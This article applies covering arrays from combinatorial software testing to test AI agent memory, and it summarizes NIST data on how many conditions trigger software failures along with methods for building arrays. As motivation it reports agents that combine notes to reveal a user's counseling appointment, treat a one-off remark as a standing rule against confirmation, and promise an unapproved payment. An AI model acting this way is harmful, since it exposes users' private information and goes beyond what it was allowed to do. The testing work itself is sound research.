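# Testing combinations of agent memories with covering arrays

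## Agents with memory and the problem of combinations

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can read files, send email, run code or make purchases on a user's behalf. Many agents also have a memory, which means they keep notes from one task and use them in later ones. Memory saves the user from repeating things, but the same request can then get different answers depending on what the agent has saved. The result of a safety test therefore holds only for the memories the agent had during the test.

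A memory that is harmless by itself may cause harm when combined with another. Checking for this is hard because the number of possible combinations doubles with every memory added. Software testers have long faced the same problem with programs that have many settings. One of their solutions is the covering array, a short table of tests that includes every combination of values for any two settings, or for any larger number the tester chooses.

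### From saving to answering

Designs for agent memory differ a good deal. Du (2026) describes them in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Adding the answer itself makes four steps.

The agent first saves a memory, during a task or after it, usually without the user asking. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved about 65 people, and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. The memory may also go further than what the user said. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent "no need to check with me" during a clean-up, and the agent records this as a general rule against asking for confirmation.

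The memory store holds everything from earlier tasks that the agent can draw on later. It may be a folder of text files, a database, or an index that places texts of similar meaning close together. Agents also summarize old entries, merge duplicates, resolve contradictions and delete entries. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes a background process that rewrites ChatGPT's memories from many past chats. For example, a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past trip once it is over. Rewriting can also lose information. In Du's example, a user tells the agent once, on the first day, never to call the production database directly. That instruction may survive one round of summarizing and be gone by the third.

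A memory store soon holds more than the model can usefully read at once, so the agent retrieves a few entries for each task. A common method is to look for the entries closest in meaning to the request. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a feature for developers who build agents on the company's Claude models, Claude lists the files in its memory directory and chooses which ones to open. In Anthropic's example, the request concerns a customer service ticket and the directory holds two files. Claude opens the file of customer service guidelines but not the one on refund policies. The retrieved context is the set of memories that reach the model for one task.

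The model then answers, with the request and the retrieved context in front of it. Du writes the loop as two equations, which look like this without their terms for goals and rewards:

*a* = π(*x*, *R*(*M*, *x*))

*M*′ = *U*(*M*, *x*, *a*, *o*)

Here *x* is the request, *M* the memory store, *R* the retrieval step, π the model and *a* its reply or action. The update step *U*, which covers both saving and summarizing, takes the old store, the request, the action and its result *o*, and produces the new store *M*′. The store affects the answer only through *R*(*M*, *x*), so an entry that retrieval leaves out has no direct influence on the current task. But every answer is also used to update the store, so one bad entry can keep affecting later tasks for a long time.

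### Two notes that are harmless apart

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session, the user mentions the code used to book it. Later the user comes across a public directory entry showing that the code stands for a counseling program at a named clinic. The agent saves the date, the code and the directory entry.

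Suppose the agent has only the booking code and the directory entry in memory, and the user asks it to write to their manager for a morning off to go to the appointment. The agent can't tell what the appointment is for from the code alone, and the directory entry explains the code but doesn't connect it to this user. With both, the agent can write that the user is going to counseling at the clinic. The manager had no need to know that, and the user never told the agent in any one conversation.

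A tester who tries the memories one at a time will pass them both. The failure occurs only when the agent has both the code and the directory entry in memory, so repeating the single-memory tests would not reveal it. Reading each note as the agent saves it doesn't help much either because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the later records that make a note sensitive do not yet exist.

A failure can depend partly on the absence of a memory, just as it can on the presence of one, so a single test with everything in the store can miss it. If the store also holds a note to keep health matters out of messages to work, the agent may write a discreet letter, and the tester learns nothing about users who never left such a note. Du's vanished instruction about the production database is another example.

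### Counting the stores

That leaves testing every combination. One memory gives two possible stores, one with it and one without, and each further memory doubles the number. Ten memories give 1,024 stores, and a hundred give 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 40 trillion years.

Testing every combination is impractical for smaller stores too. Dash and colleagues collected about 32 entries per person. Thirty-two memories make 4.3 billion possible stores, and testing a single request against all of them, at ten seconds a test, would take more than 1,300 years.

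Retrieval reduces the number of memory combinations an agent can use at once, but still leaves too many to test exhaustively. Yang and colleagues limited the memory systems in their experiments to five retrieved items per task, yet there are about 79 million ways to pick five or fewer memories out of a hundred. The tester also cannot choose freely among these combinations, because the agent's retrieval step selects the memories.

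### A covering array small enough to check by hand

Testers call anything that can vary between tests a factor. Here, each factor is whether a certain memory is in the store. The settings a factor can take are its values, here present (1) or absent (0). A *t*-way combination gives a value to each of *t* chosen factors. For example, "booking code present, directory entry present" and "booking code present, directory entry absent" are both 2-way combinations.

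Call the three memories from the example A (the date), B (the booking code) and C (the directory entry). Three yes/no factors have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, from 000, the empty store, to 111, the store with all three. Four of the eight are enough to contain every 2-way combination:

| Test | A: date | B: booking code | C: directory entry | In the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
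| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | booking code, directory entry |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | date, directory entry |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | date, booking code |

To check this, cover any one of the three memory columns and read the other two from top to bottom. Whichever column is covered, the settings 00, 01, 10 and 11 all turn up:

| Pair | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
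| A and C | 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 |
| B and C | 00 | 11 | 01 | 10 |

Fewer tests would not be enough, because two memories have four possible combinations of settings and each test can cover only one. Without test 2, for example, no test would include both the booking code and the directory entry, so the indiscreet letter to the manager would go unnoticed.

Testing the memories one at a time also takes four tests: 000, 100, 010 and 001. The first uses an empty store to check whether the agent fails even without memories. Each of the others uses a single memory, so no two memories are ever present together.

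A table with this property is called a covering array. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) gives the general definition. A covering array CA(*N*; *t*, *k*, *v*) has *N* rows and *k* columns, each cell holds one of *v* values, and for any choice of *t* columns, each of the *v*^*t* possible settings appears in at least one row. The number *t* is the array's strength. In testing, the rows are tests and the columns are factors. The table above is a CA(4; 2, 3, 2), so its strength is two.

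In that table each setting of each pair happens to appear exactly once. That makes it an orthogonal array too, which statisticians use to plan experiments and in which every setting of each pair must appear equally often. In a covering array each setting has to appear only at least once, so it can need fewer tests. With four yes/no factors there are sixteen combinations, and an orthogonal array of strength two needs eight rows. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a covering array with five: 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110.

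A strength-two array need not cover every combination of three factors. A letter could reveal the counseling, the clinic and the date the user goes there only if the agent had all three memories, and that combination, 111, is not among the four rows. To test for such a letter, a tester needs strength three. With only three factors, that means running all eight combinations, so the array saves no tests. It saves tests when there are many factors and *t* stays small.

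According to NIST, *n* factors with *v* values each have *v*^*t* × C(*n*, *t*) different *t*-way combinations, where C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* factors out of *n*. A hundred yes/no memories therefore have 4 × 4,950 = 19,800 settings of pairs and 8 × 161,700 = 1,293,600 settings of triples. A single test fixes all hundred memories as present or absent, so it contains one setting for each of the 4,950 pairs. By a formula that Hiess and Kampel cite for yes/no factors at strength two, ten well-chosen tests contain all 19,800 pair settings.

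### What the method needs from agent memory

Ten tests are a poor substitute for 10^30 unless two things hold, and neither is obvious for agents.

If every failure needs at most *t* conditions, a covering array of strength *t* contains the conditions for every one of them. Testing with it is then "in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing", according to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. Ordinary software comes close to having such a limit, since most of its failures need one or two conditions and almost none need more than six. Failures caused by agent memory may have no such limit. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer's assistant that exposes credentials after weeks of routine use, and attributes this partly to the volume of memory, which weakens the effect of safety instructions. When volume is the cause,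 no particular pair or triple of memories produces the failure, so a covering array is not guaranteed to find it.

To test combinations of memories with a covering array, a tester must be able to describe memory as factors and set them. Setting them is easy with Anthropic's tool because the files sit in storage that the developer controls, so a tester can add or remove one before each run. It is harder with consumer products because a tester cannot switch off a memory without knowing that it exists. OpenAI notes on a help page that the memory summary ChatGPT shows its users may not include every detail that memory can reference. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, also found a gap between what the agents store and what users can see. Even when a tester can see and change everything in the store, the agent may not retrieve every memory in it. If a row of the array puts two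 memories in the store and the agent retrieves only one, that run has not tested the pair.

Summarizing causes a further difficulty because it can merge separate factors. In a case from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, an office agent processes two authorized emails, one about a £15,000 severance payment for one employee and one about a £25,000 payment for another. The agent condenses them into a note that European staff receive between £15,000 and £25,000. When a third employee asks what to expect, the agent promises £20,000, which neither email mentions and nobody had approved. A tester who had listed the two emails as two factors would find only one entry in the store, and deleting one of the emails would leave its contents in the summary.

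## How many conditions it takes to trigger a software failure

The strength a covering array needs depends on how many conditions must occur together to make a program fail. NIST studied this question from 1999 to 2004, starting with recalls of medical devices. Wallace and Kuhn (2001), in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, describe a ventilator that could fail when its altitude was set to 0 meters and its delivery rate was below 2.2 liters per minute. A test that met only one of these conditions would not have revealed the problem.

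*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) defines the failure-triggering fault interaction number, or failure-triggering number, as the number of conditions required to trigger a failure. For the ventilator it is two, because any test that combines an altitude of 0 with a low enough delivery rate will expose the problem, whatever the other settings are.

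The code behind such a failure can be very simple. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives an example in which a program first checks whether the pressure is below 10. If it is, the program checks whether the volume is above 300, and if that is also true, it runs the faulty code. A test that meets only one of these conditions never reaches the fault.

The count also depends on what the tester allows to vary. The agent writes its indiscreet letter to the manager under two conditions, the presence of the booking code and of the directory entry. If only some of the stores under test hold the note about health matters, the absence of that note is a third condition. A factor that never varies can hide a condition. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers built more than 95,000 versions of the Linux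 kernel with different options switched on. Many builds failed because an option needed a tool that was missing. Such a failure seems to have only one condition if the tester varies only the options, because the tool is missing from every test.

### Six sets of failures

Wallace and Kuhn studied US Food and Drug Administration records of medical devices that manufacturers had recalled over software problems between 1983 and 1997. None of the failures had caused a death or serious injury. They could identify the type of fault in 342 recalls, but only 109 had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the failure. About two thirds of the 109 needed just one condition. One device, for example, showed the wrong kind of warning when used with old electrodes.

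Only three of the 109 needed more than two conditions, so tests of all pairs of settings could have detected the other 106. Wallace and Kuhn give this share as 98%, but it is 97%, the figure in NIST's later publications. The most complex failure was in a pump and needed four conditions. It could occur when the pump had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump time and the battery was charged. As Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) point out in *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a set of tests that covers only pairs is unlikely to include a particular combination of four.

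*An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) examined bugs in two larger programs still in development, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. Kuhn and Reilly took 194 reports from Mozilla's public bug database, all marked as verified, fixed and critical, and 171 from an older Apache database. For each report, they counted the conditions needed to trigger the bug. For instance, one Mozilla window stayed blank until the user typed a search term. They counted this as one condition because opening the window was enough to trigger the bug. Over 70% of the bugs in each program needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six.

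Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo added 329 error reports from a large system for managing scientific data at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. These errors came up during development and integration testing, when developers check that the parts of a system work together. None of the errors needed more than four conditions to trigger it.

NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* also lists a 2006 dissertation by K. Z. Bell, which supplied data on failures in network security software, and a 2006 study by Kuhn and Okun of a module from TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft. The errors in the TCAS module were seeded, meaning they were put into the code on purpose. They are useful for comparing sets of tests but are weaker evidence of how many conditions it takes to trigger natural failures.

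The table gives the figures from *Practical Combinatorial Testing* for all six. Each figure is the percentage of failures that need at most the given number of conditions to trigger them.

| Software | Origin of the failures | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Released products | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mozilla browser | Development | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
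| Apache server | Development | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system | Development | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | Released products | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS module | Seeded errors | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Most failures take one or two conditions to trigger, and none takes more than six. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. Testing every pair of conditions would miss the conditions for 3% of the medical device failures but 38% of the network security failures. The difference between systems is much smaller when testing every combination of four, which would cover the conditions for at least 89% of the failures in each system.

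The limit of six rests on little data. Only the browser and the server had failures that took six conditions to trigger, and Kuhn and Reilly's percentages work out to no more than about seven such reports in total. The Apache figures also don't decline steadily, since no bug there took five conditions but 3.6% took six.

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei also examined 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make a system unavailable. Of these, 93% took one condition to trigger, and none took more than three. They kept this data separate from the rest because it covers only one kind of failure.

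Failures that require many conditions may be rare because programs seldom make decisions that depend on many variables. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei checked this using data on the software of five airborne systems, looking at the 7,685 expressions that decide which instructions run next or whether a loop continues. About 74% contained a single variable and 94% contained at most two. The percentages of NASA errors that needed one condition or at most two are nearly the same. The browser, server and network failures needed more conditions, perhaps because a program often has to pass several such decisions before it reaches a fault, as in the sketch with pressure and volume.

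The same data give no reason to think six is a hard limit. Nineteen of the expressions had seven or more variables, and one had 19. A failure there wouldn't necessarily need 19 conditions, because if the variables are alternatives, one may be enough. But a programmer can write code that fails only when seven or more conditions are true.

### From the records to a test strength

If no failure in a program needs more than *t* conditions, a covering array of strength *t* is as good as testing every combination. The array also catches failures that need fewer than *t* conditions, because those conditions are always part of some *t*-way combination in it. This is true provided the program fails whenever the conditions for a failure hold.

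Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo give the example of a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values. Testing every combination of settings would take 10^20 tests, but they roughly estimate that 20,000 tests could cover all the 4-way combinations.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo attach two conditions to the argument. The first is that each variable has only a small set of separate values. The ventilator's delivery rate can be any number within a range, so it doesn't meet this condition. The usual solution is to divide the range into classes, test one value from each and assume that the program treats all values in a class alike. If the tester puts all rates below 5 liters per minute in one class and picks 4, the tests will include "altitude 0, low rate" and still miss the failure. They therefore call this kind of testing "pseudoexhaustive".

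The second condition is that failures do not depend on complex sequences of events. An ordinary covering array determines which values occur together in a test, but not the order of events. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complicated series of events left critical processes waiting for one another. A covering array could contain all the values involved and still never produce that series. Agent memory may have the same problem, since the order in which an agent saves and merges its notes can affect their final content.

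Kuhn and Reilly add that, in practice, testers must be able to list the relevant conditions from the program's specification. This looked feasible for Apache, because the same conditions often appeared in several bug reports. In Mozilla, almost every condition appeared in only one report, so at about two conditions per bug, a tester would have had to think of several hundred in advance to cover them all.

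The argument also requires a value for *t*, and Kuhn and Reilly concede that nobody can know in advance how many conditions it will take to trigger a system's failures. The best available guide is the record of similar systems, which a new type of system lacks. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo suggest that if a type of application has a long history in which no failure needed more than four conditions, its testers might cover all 5-way combinations, which leaves a margin of one. They consider strengths from four to six appropriate for software that must be highly dependable.

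The medical device, browser, server and NASA sets contain about 800 reports in total, and none of the failures needed more than six conditions. If these reports were a random sample of failures in such software, the true share needing seven or more could still be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But they were not a random sample, and the ways they differ from one matter more than the number of reports.

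### What the records leave out

The largest gap is in the medical device data. Wallace and Kuhn had to exclude 233 of the 342 recalls, many of which gave the cause simply as "software error". Pair testing could detect 97% of the other 109 failures, and that figure would hold for all 342 if the excluded failures were similar. They may have needed more conditions, though, because failures with many conditions are likely to be the hardest to work out, and a manufacturer who had not worked out what triggered a failure would have had little to write down. If all 233 needed more than two conditions, the share that pair testing could detect would fall to 31%. The true share is probably much higher than that, but it can't be determined from the records.

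The browser and server reports had more detail, but it was hard to decide which conditions to count. Apache users often listed their configuration settings without indicating which ones mattered. Kuhn and Reilly warn that perhaps only one or two settings in such a list were essential, so some bugs counted as having six conditions may have had fewer. For Mozilla, the count could be too low, because reports often named the function that triggered a bug. If that function changed several settings, a bug with several conditions was recorded as having one. Some Apache reports gave only a web page that caused the fault, which made it hard to tell what on the page was responsible.

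A more basic problem is that a bug database contains only the bugs people found. Kuhn and Reilly did not know how thoroughly anyone had tested the two programs, and they note that the bugs found may have been the easier ones. Their choice of Mozilla reports probably adds to this effect, because all of those bugs had been fixed, and developers find it much easier to fix a failure they can reproduce.

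*What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "survivorship bias" for the general problem that researchers design testing tools around the bugs those tools already catch, and learn little about the ones they miss. Of the roughly 193,500 defects it collected from open-source projects, only 7,128 (3.7%) had escaped testing and were found after release. In the C and C++ projects, these took longer to fix than defects found earlier and needed more complex changes. The study compared the defects' code and its history, so it doesn't show whether the escaped defects also needed more conditions to trigger them.

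*The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* (Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues, 2016) found that Mandelbugs tend to involve more factors than Bohrbugs. A Bohrbug depends only on direct factors, such as the user's input, and is often easy to reproduce. A Mandelbug also depends on at least one indirect factor, such as the timing of events or the state of the machine, and is generally much harder to reproduce. If developers are also less likely to track down and record Mandelbugs, bug databases will make failures look simpler than they are. Combinatorial tests can still find Mandelbugs, but only if the indirect factors are present when the tests run.

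The table gives mixed support for the idea that testing removes the easy failures first, leaving released products with failures that need more conditions than those found during development. The medical devices were already on the market, yet their failures were easier to trigger than those in the development projects, which surprised Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo. Kuhn and Reilly suggest that the devices may have been smaller and less complex. But the network security software was also on the market, and only 17% of its failures needed a single condition, the lowest figure reported. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei still think that the failures left after testing and use may need more conditions. If so, a strength based on a product's early bugs could be too low for the ones that remain.

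### Later evidence

Later data in tutorial slides published by SBA Research (2019) extend the curves with further failures from Apache and the MySQL database program, and with data sets labeled DSCS and NeoKylin. None of these failures needed more than six conditions. NIST says on its website that it has seen no failures that need seven or more, and describes them as apparently "extremely rare". The added data make the pattern look less like an accident of the first few systems, but they too can include only failures that somebody found.

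Linux is a harder test because its kernel has more than 16,000 options (Abal, Melo and colleagues, 2017). Their paper, *Variability Bugs in Highly-Configurable Systems*, collects 98 bugs that appear only with some choices of options, from Linux and three smaller programs. One Linux bug occurs when the driver for a certain chip is on and an option for handling interrupts is off. The driver then tries to use data that was never set. This failure needs two conditions, and a test with every option switched on would miss it.

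Some Linux bugs need more conditions. *Configuration-dependent Fault Localization* (2019) describes one that involves about five options, one of which has to be off. That is still within the limit, but testing pairs or triples of options would find it only by chance.

The 98 bugs cannot show how common such cases are. Abal and colleagues looked only at bugs that developers had already fixed, and gave low priority to very complex fixes because these were hard to understand. They therefore draw no conclusions about proportions. CoPro, a tool presented in *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019), found 17 bugs missing from their database, including some the paper calls "high-degree", meaning they depend on many options. This is what one would expect if people tend to overlook complex bugs.

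In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017) studied 119 reports of failures that users had run into with the office program OpenOffice, the content management system Nuxeo and three plugins for the programming tool Eclipse. They judged that 70% of the failures came from faults that are very hard to detect before release, most often because there are too many combinations to test.

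Still, of the 70 hard cases for which Gazzola and colleagues could count the steps, 54 took three user actions or fewer to trigger. This fits the interaction rule, but steps are not the same as conditions. The count starts from a state in which the failure is already possible, for example with a certain file on the user's computer, and that state may itself involve several conditions.

One of the OpenOffice failures shows that testers can miss a bug even when few conditions trigger it. When a user changed a paragraph to bold italics, text in brackets disappeared if the font was Verdana. The failure depended on three conditions (the font, the brackets and the change of style), so a covering array of strength three could have caught it. But the array would have contained that combination only if the tester had listed Verdana among the fonts and brackets among the characters to try. Gazzola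 and colleagues also describe an Eclipse plugin that failed on any folder whose name ended in a space. This failure depended on only one condition, but the specification did not mention such names, so a tester working from it would have had no reason to include one.

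## Covering arrays: how small they can be and how they are built

The failure records suggest testing at strengths from two to six. Each row of a covering array is one test, so the amount of testing depends on how many rows the array needs at each strength. For a hundred yes/no memories, ten tests are enough to cover all pairs, but covering every combination of six takes far more.

### The fewest rows possible

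CA(*N*; *t*, *k*, *v*) is a covering array of strength *t* with *N* rows, *k* columns and *v* values. Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, write CAN(*t*, *k*, *v*) for the smallest *N* for which such an array exists. This number is at least *v*^*t*, because any *t* columns have *v*^*t* possible settings and each row covers only one of them. Yes/no factors therefore need at least 4 rows for pairs and at least 64 for combinations of six.

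A table with exactly *v*^*t* rows can contain each setting only once, so it is also an orthogonal array. The balance of an orthogonal array helps experimenters estimate the effect of each factor separately. A tester who only wants to know whether some combination causes a failure doesn't need that balance, and so needs far fewer rows. Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, prints a covering array that contains all triples of ten yes/no factors in 13 rows, while an orthogonal array for the same factors needs 24.

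The difference grows with the number of factors. For a hundred memories, a covering array of strength two needs ten rows, while an orthogonal array of the same strength needs 104. If +1 marks a memory that is present and −1 one that is absent, each column is a vector. In the orthogonal array, any two columns are perpendicular to each other and to a column of ones. A table with *N* rows can have at most *N* mutually perpendicular columns, so the hundred memory columns and the column of ones require at least 101 rows. The number of rows must also be a multiple of four, which raises the minimum to 104.

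### All pairs of a hundred memories in ten tests

Mathematicians know the exact minimum number of rows needed to cover all pairs of yes/no factors. Colbourn credits the result to Katona and to Kleitman and Spencer, who found it independently. A table with *N* rows can cover all pairs among up to C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉) factors, where ⌈*N*/2⌉ is *N*/2 rounded up. Nine rows are enough for C(8, 5) = 56 factors and ten rows for C(9, 5) = 126, so a hundred memories need ten rows.

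Such tables are easy to write down. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, describe Kleitman and Spencer's method, which starts with a row of ones. Each column then gets a few more ones, in a different arrangement for every column, until half its cells (rounded down) hold a one. With six rows, each column gets two more ones in the remaining five rows. There are C(5, 2) = 10 ways to place them, so the table has room for ten factors:

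| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With ten rows, the same method gives each column five ones and five zeros. Every column has a one in the first row, so any two columns cover the setting 11. They have equally many ones but in different places, so each has a one somewhere that the other has a zero, which covers 10 and 01. The two columns have ten ones between them, but two of these share the first row, so the ones take up at most nine rows. That leaves at least one row where both columns have a zero, which covers 00.

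Adding memories costs very little at this strength. Fourteen rows are enough for 1,716 factors, and 24 rows for more than 1.3 million.

The tests don't resemble ordinary use, though. One of the ten puts all hundred memories in the store, and the others contain about 44 each on average. An agent that retrieves five memories per task would leave most of the stored memories unread, so a limited context calls for a related structure, the covering design. A failed test also leaves 4,950 pairs as possible causes, and finding the right one takes further tests or larger tables known as locating and detecting arrays.

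### What random tables guarantee

Sarkar and Colbourn wrote in 2016 that nobody had found such an exact formula for any other strength or number of values. Mathematicians work with upper bounds for these cases, and the simplest comes from filling a table at random.

Suppose every cell gets one of the *v* values with equal probability. A particular setting of *t* columns then appears in a given row with probability 1/*v*^*t*, and it is missing from all *N* rows with probability (1 − 1/*v*^*t*)^*N*. There are C(*k*, *t*) · *v*^*t* settings in total, so the expected number of missing settings is

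C(*k*, *t*) · *v*^*t* · (1 − 1/*v*^*t*)^*N*

The number missing from any actual table is a whole number. If the average over all possible tables is below 1, at least one table must have none missing, and that table is a covering array. The average falls below 1 once

*N* > ln(C(*k*, *t*) · *v*^*t*) / −ln(1 − 1/*v*^*t*)

For a hundred yes/no memories, this gives the following numbers:

| Strength | Settings to cover | Lower bound *v*^*t* | Rows by the random bound |
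|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,800 | 4 | 35 |
| 3 | 1,293,600 | 8 | 106 |
| 4 | 62,739,600 | 16 | 279 |
| 6 | 76,291,353,600 | 64 | 1,592 |

The argument proves that an array of each size exists but does not identify one. For pairs, a tester can easily find one by generating a few random tables and checking them. With 35 rows, the expected number of missing settings is 0.84, so at least 16% of random tables are complete. With 51 rows, more than 99% are complete.

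The exact minimum for pairs is 10, far below the bound of 35. The bound is still useful for planning because it can be calculated for any strength and any number of memories, and the minimum is never higher.

On average, a random row covers 1/*v*^*t* of the settings still missing. For yes/no factors, this is a quarter at strength two but only one in 64 at strength six. Going from 100 to 1,000 memories multiplies the number of pair settings by about 100. Since each row covers a quarter of the pair settings still missing, 16 more rows offset this increase, and the formula's bound on the number of rows rises from 35 to 51. For triples, it rises from 106 to 158.

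When *k* is large, the bound is roughly *t* · *v*^*t* · ln *k*. It grows much faster with the strength *t*, which is in the exponent, than with the number of factors *k*, which appears only inside the logarithm. With 100 memories, going from strength three to four raises the bound by 173 rows, over three times the increase from going from 100 to 1,000 memories at strength three.

The number of rows in any covering array must grow at least logarithmically with the number of factors. If two columns were identical, those two factors would never take different values in the same row, so all *k* columns must differ. A table with *N* rows has only *v*^*N* possible columns, so *N* must be at least the logarithm of *k* to base *v*.

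Sarkar and Colbourn improve on the random bound by stopping the random construction early. The last random rows each cover very few new settings, so it takes fewer rows to leave some settings missing and then add one row for each. For 54 factors with three values at strength six, the random bound is 17,236 rows. Stopping after 12,402 and adding rows for the missing settings gives 13,162, while the best array known at the time had 17,197. The same calculation for a hundred yes/no memories at strength six gives 1,391 rows instead of 1,592.

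### Building the table one test at a time

A generator can usually produce a smaller array than random selection would by choosing each row based on the earlier ones. *The AETG System* (Cohen, Dalal and colleagues, 1997) describes a widely imitated program of this kind, developed at the telephone research company Bellcore.

One introductory example is a telephone call with four factors: the type of call, who pays, how the caller's phone connects to the network and whether the call succeeds. Each factor has three values, giving 81 possible tests. Starting from a default call and changing one factor at a time takes nine tests, but covers only 30 of the 54 possible pairs of values from different factors. A well-chosen set of nine tests covers all 54 pairs.

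Cohen and colleagues prove that a good next test always exists. Suppose *U* pair settings are still missing and every factor has *v* values. Each missing setting occurs in 1/*v*² of all possible tests, so the average test contains *U*/*v*² of them, and at least one test contains that many or more. Choosing the best test at each step therefore covers at least a fraction 1/*v*² of the missing settings, so the number of tests grows logarithmically, as in the random bound.

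Finding the best test is another matter. Colbourn shows that this problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. AETG instead makes a number of candidate tests and keeps the one that covers the most new settings. It builds each candidate as follows:

1. Choose the factor and value that appear in the most missing pair settings.
2. Put the other factors in random order.
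3. Go through them in that order, giving each the value that adds the most new pairs with the values already chosen.

Take four yes/no memories A, B, C and D, which have 24 pair settings, and suppose the first test is 0000. It covers six settings and leaves 18. The value 1 now appears in more of the missing settings than 0, so the next candidate might start with A = 1. If B comes next, either value adds one new setting, and the program may pick B = 0. For C, the value 0 would add only the setting with A, because B = 0 and C = 0 have already occurred together. The value 1 adds two settings, so C = 1. The same comparison gives D = 1. The resulting candidate, 1011, covers six new settings.

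The program might next add 0110 and then 1101, each covering five more settings. The two settings left are A absent with D present and A present with D absent. No single test can contain both, so the table has six rows, although five are enough for four memories. For four yes/no factors, taking the best available test at every step always leads to six rows, however ties are broken. Building a five-row table requires choosing, at some step, a test that covers fewer new settings than the best one available.

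Cohen and colleagues found that 50 candidates per row worked well and that more made little difference. Running the whole program 50 times with different random orders and keeping the smallest table sometimes cut the number of tests by another 10 to 20%.

One weakness of this procedure is that it compares each value only with the values already chosen. Colbourn points out that when a program picks a value for the fifth of a hundred factors, the 95 factors still to come arguably matter more than the four already fixed. The density algorithm accounts for the remaining factors by calculating how many new pairs each value would cover on average if those factors got random values. The resulting test is guaranteed to cover at least as many new pairs as the average test, which is enough for the proof of logarithmic growth.

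AETG's advantage is that a tester can supply tests for it to include, or fix some values and let the program fill in the rest. Because it looks for missing settings, it must record which ones it has covered, and at high strength this record becomes large. For a hundred memories at strength six, even one bit per setting takes about 9.5 gigabytes. *Combinatorial Design Theory and Applications for Software Testing* (Kampel, 2024) develops versions of AETG that use less computer memory.

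### Building the table one factor at a time

*IPOG*, by Lei, Kacker and colleagues, instead builds the array one factor at a time. It starts with every combination of values for the first *t* factors, then adds each remaining factor in two steps. Horizontal growth adds a value for the new factor to every existing test, choosing the value that covers the most missing settings. Vertical growth then adds new tests to cover the settings that are still missing.

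*Pairwise Testing and Beyond*, a set of slides on an earlier, pairwise version of the method, has a small example with two factors that take two values each and one that takes three. We can treat the first two, A and B, as memories that are absent (0) or present (1), and the third, C, as a memory that is absent (0), saved in full (1) or saved as a summary (2). The table starts with the four combinations of A and B, and C is added next.

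| Test | A | B | C | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | horizontal |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | horizontal |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | horizontal |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | horizontal |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | vertical |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | vertical |

Twelve pair settings involve C, six with A and six with B. In test 1, every value of C covers two new pair settings, so the program can choose C = 0. In test 2, C = 1 covers two new settings, while C = 0 would cover only one because A = 0 and C = 0 already occur together in test 1. Test 3 gets C = 2 for the same reason. In test 4, C = 0 is best because it has not yet occurred with A = 1 or B = 1.

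Horizontal growth has covered eight settings and left four uncovered: A = 1 with C = 1, B = 0 with C = 1, A = 0 with C = 2, and B = 1 with C = 2. Test 5 covers two of these and test 6 covers the other two. Six tests are the minimum because B and C alone have six settings.

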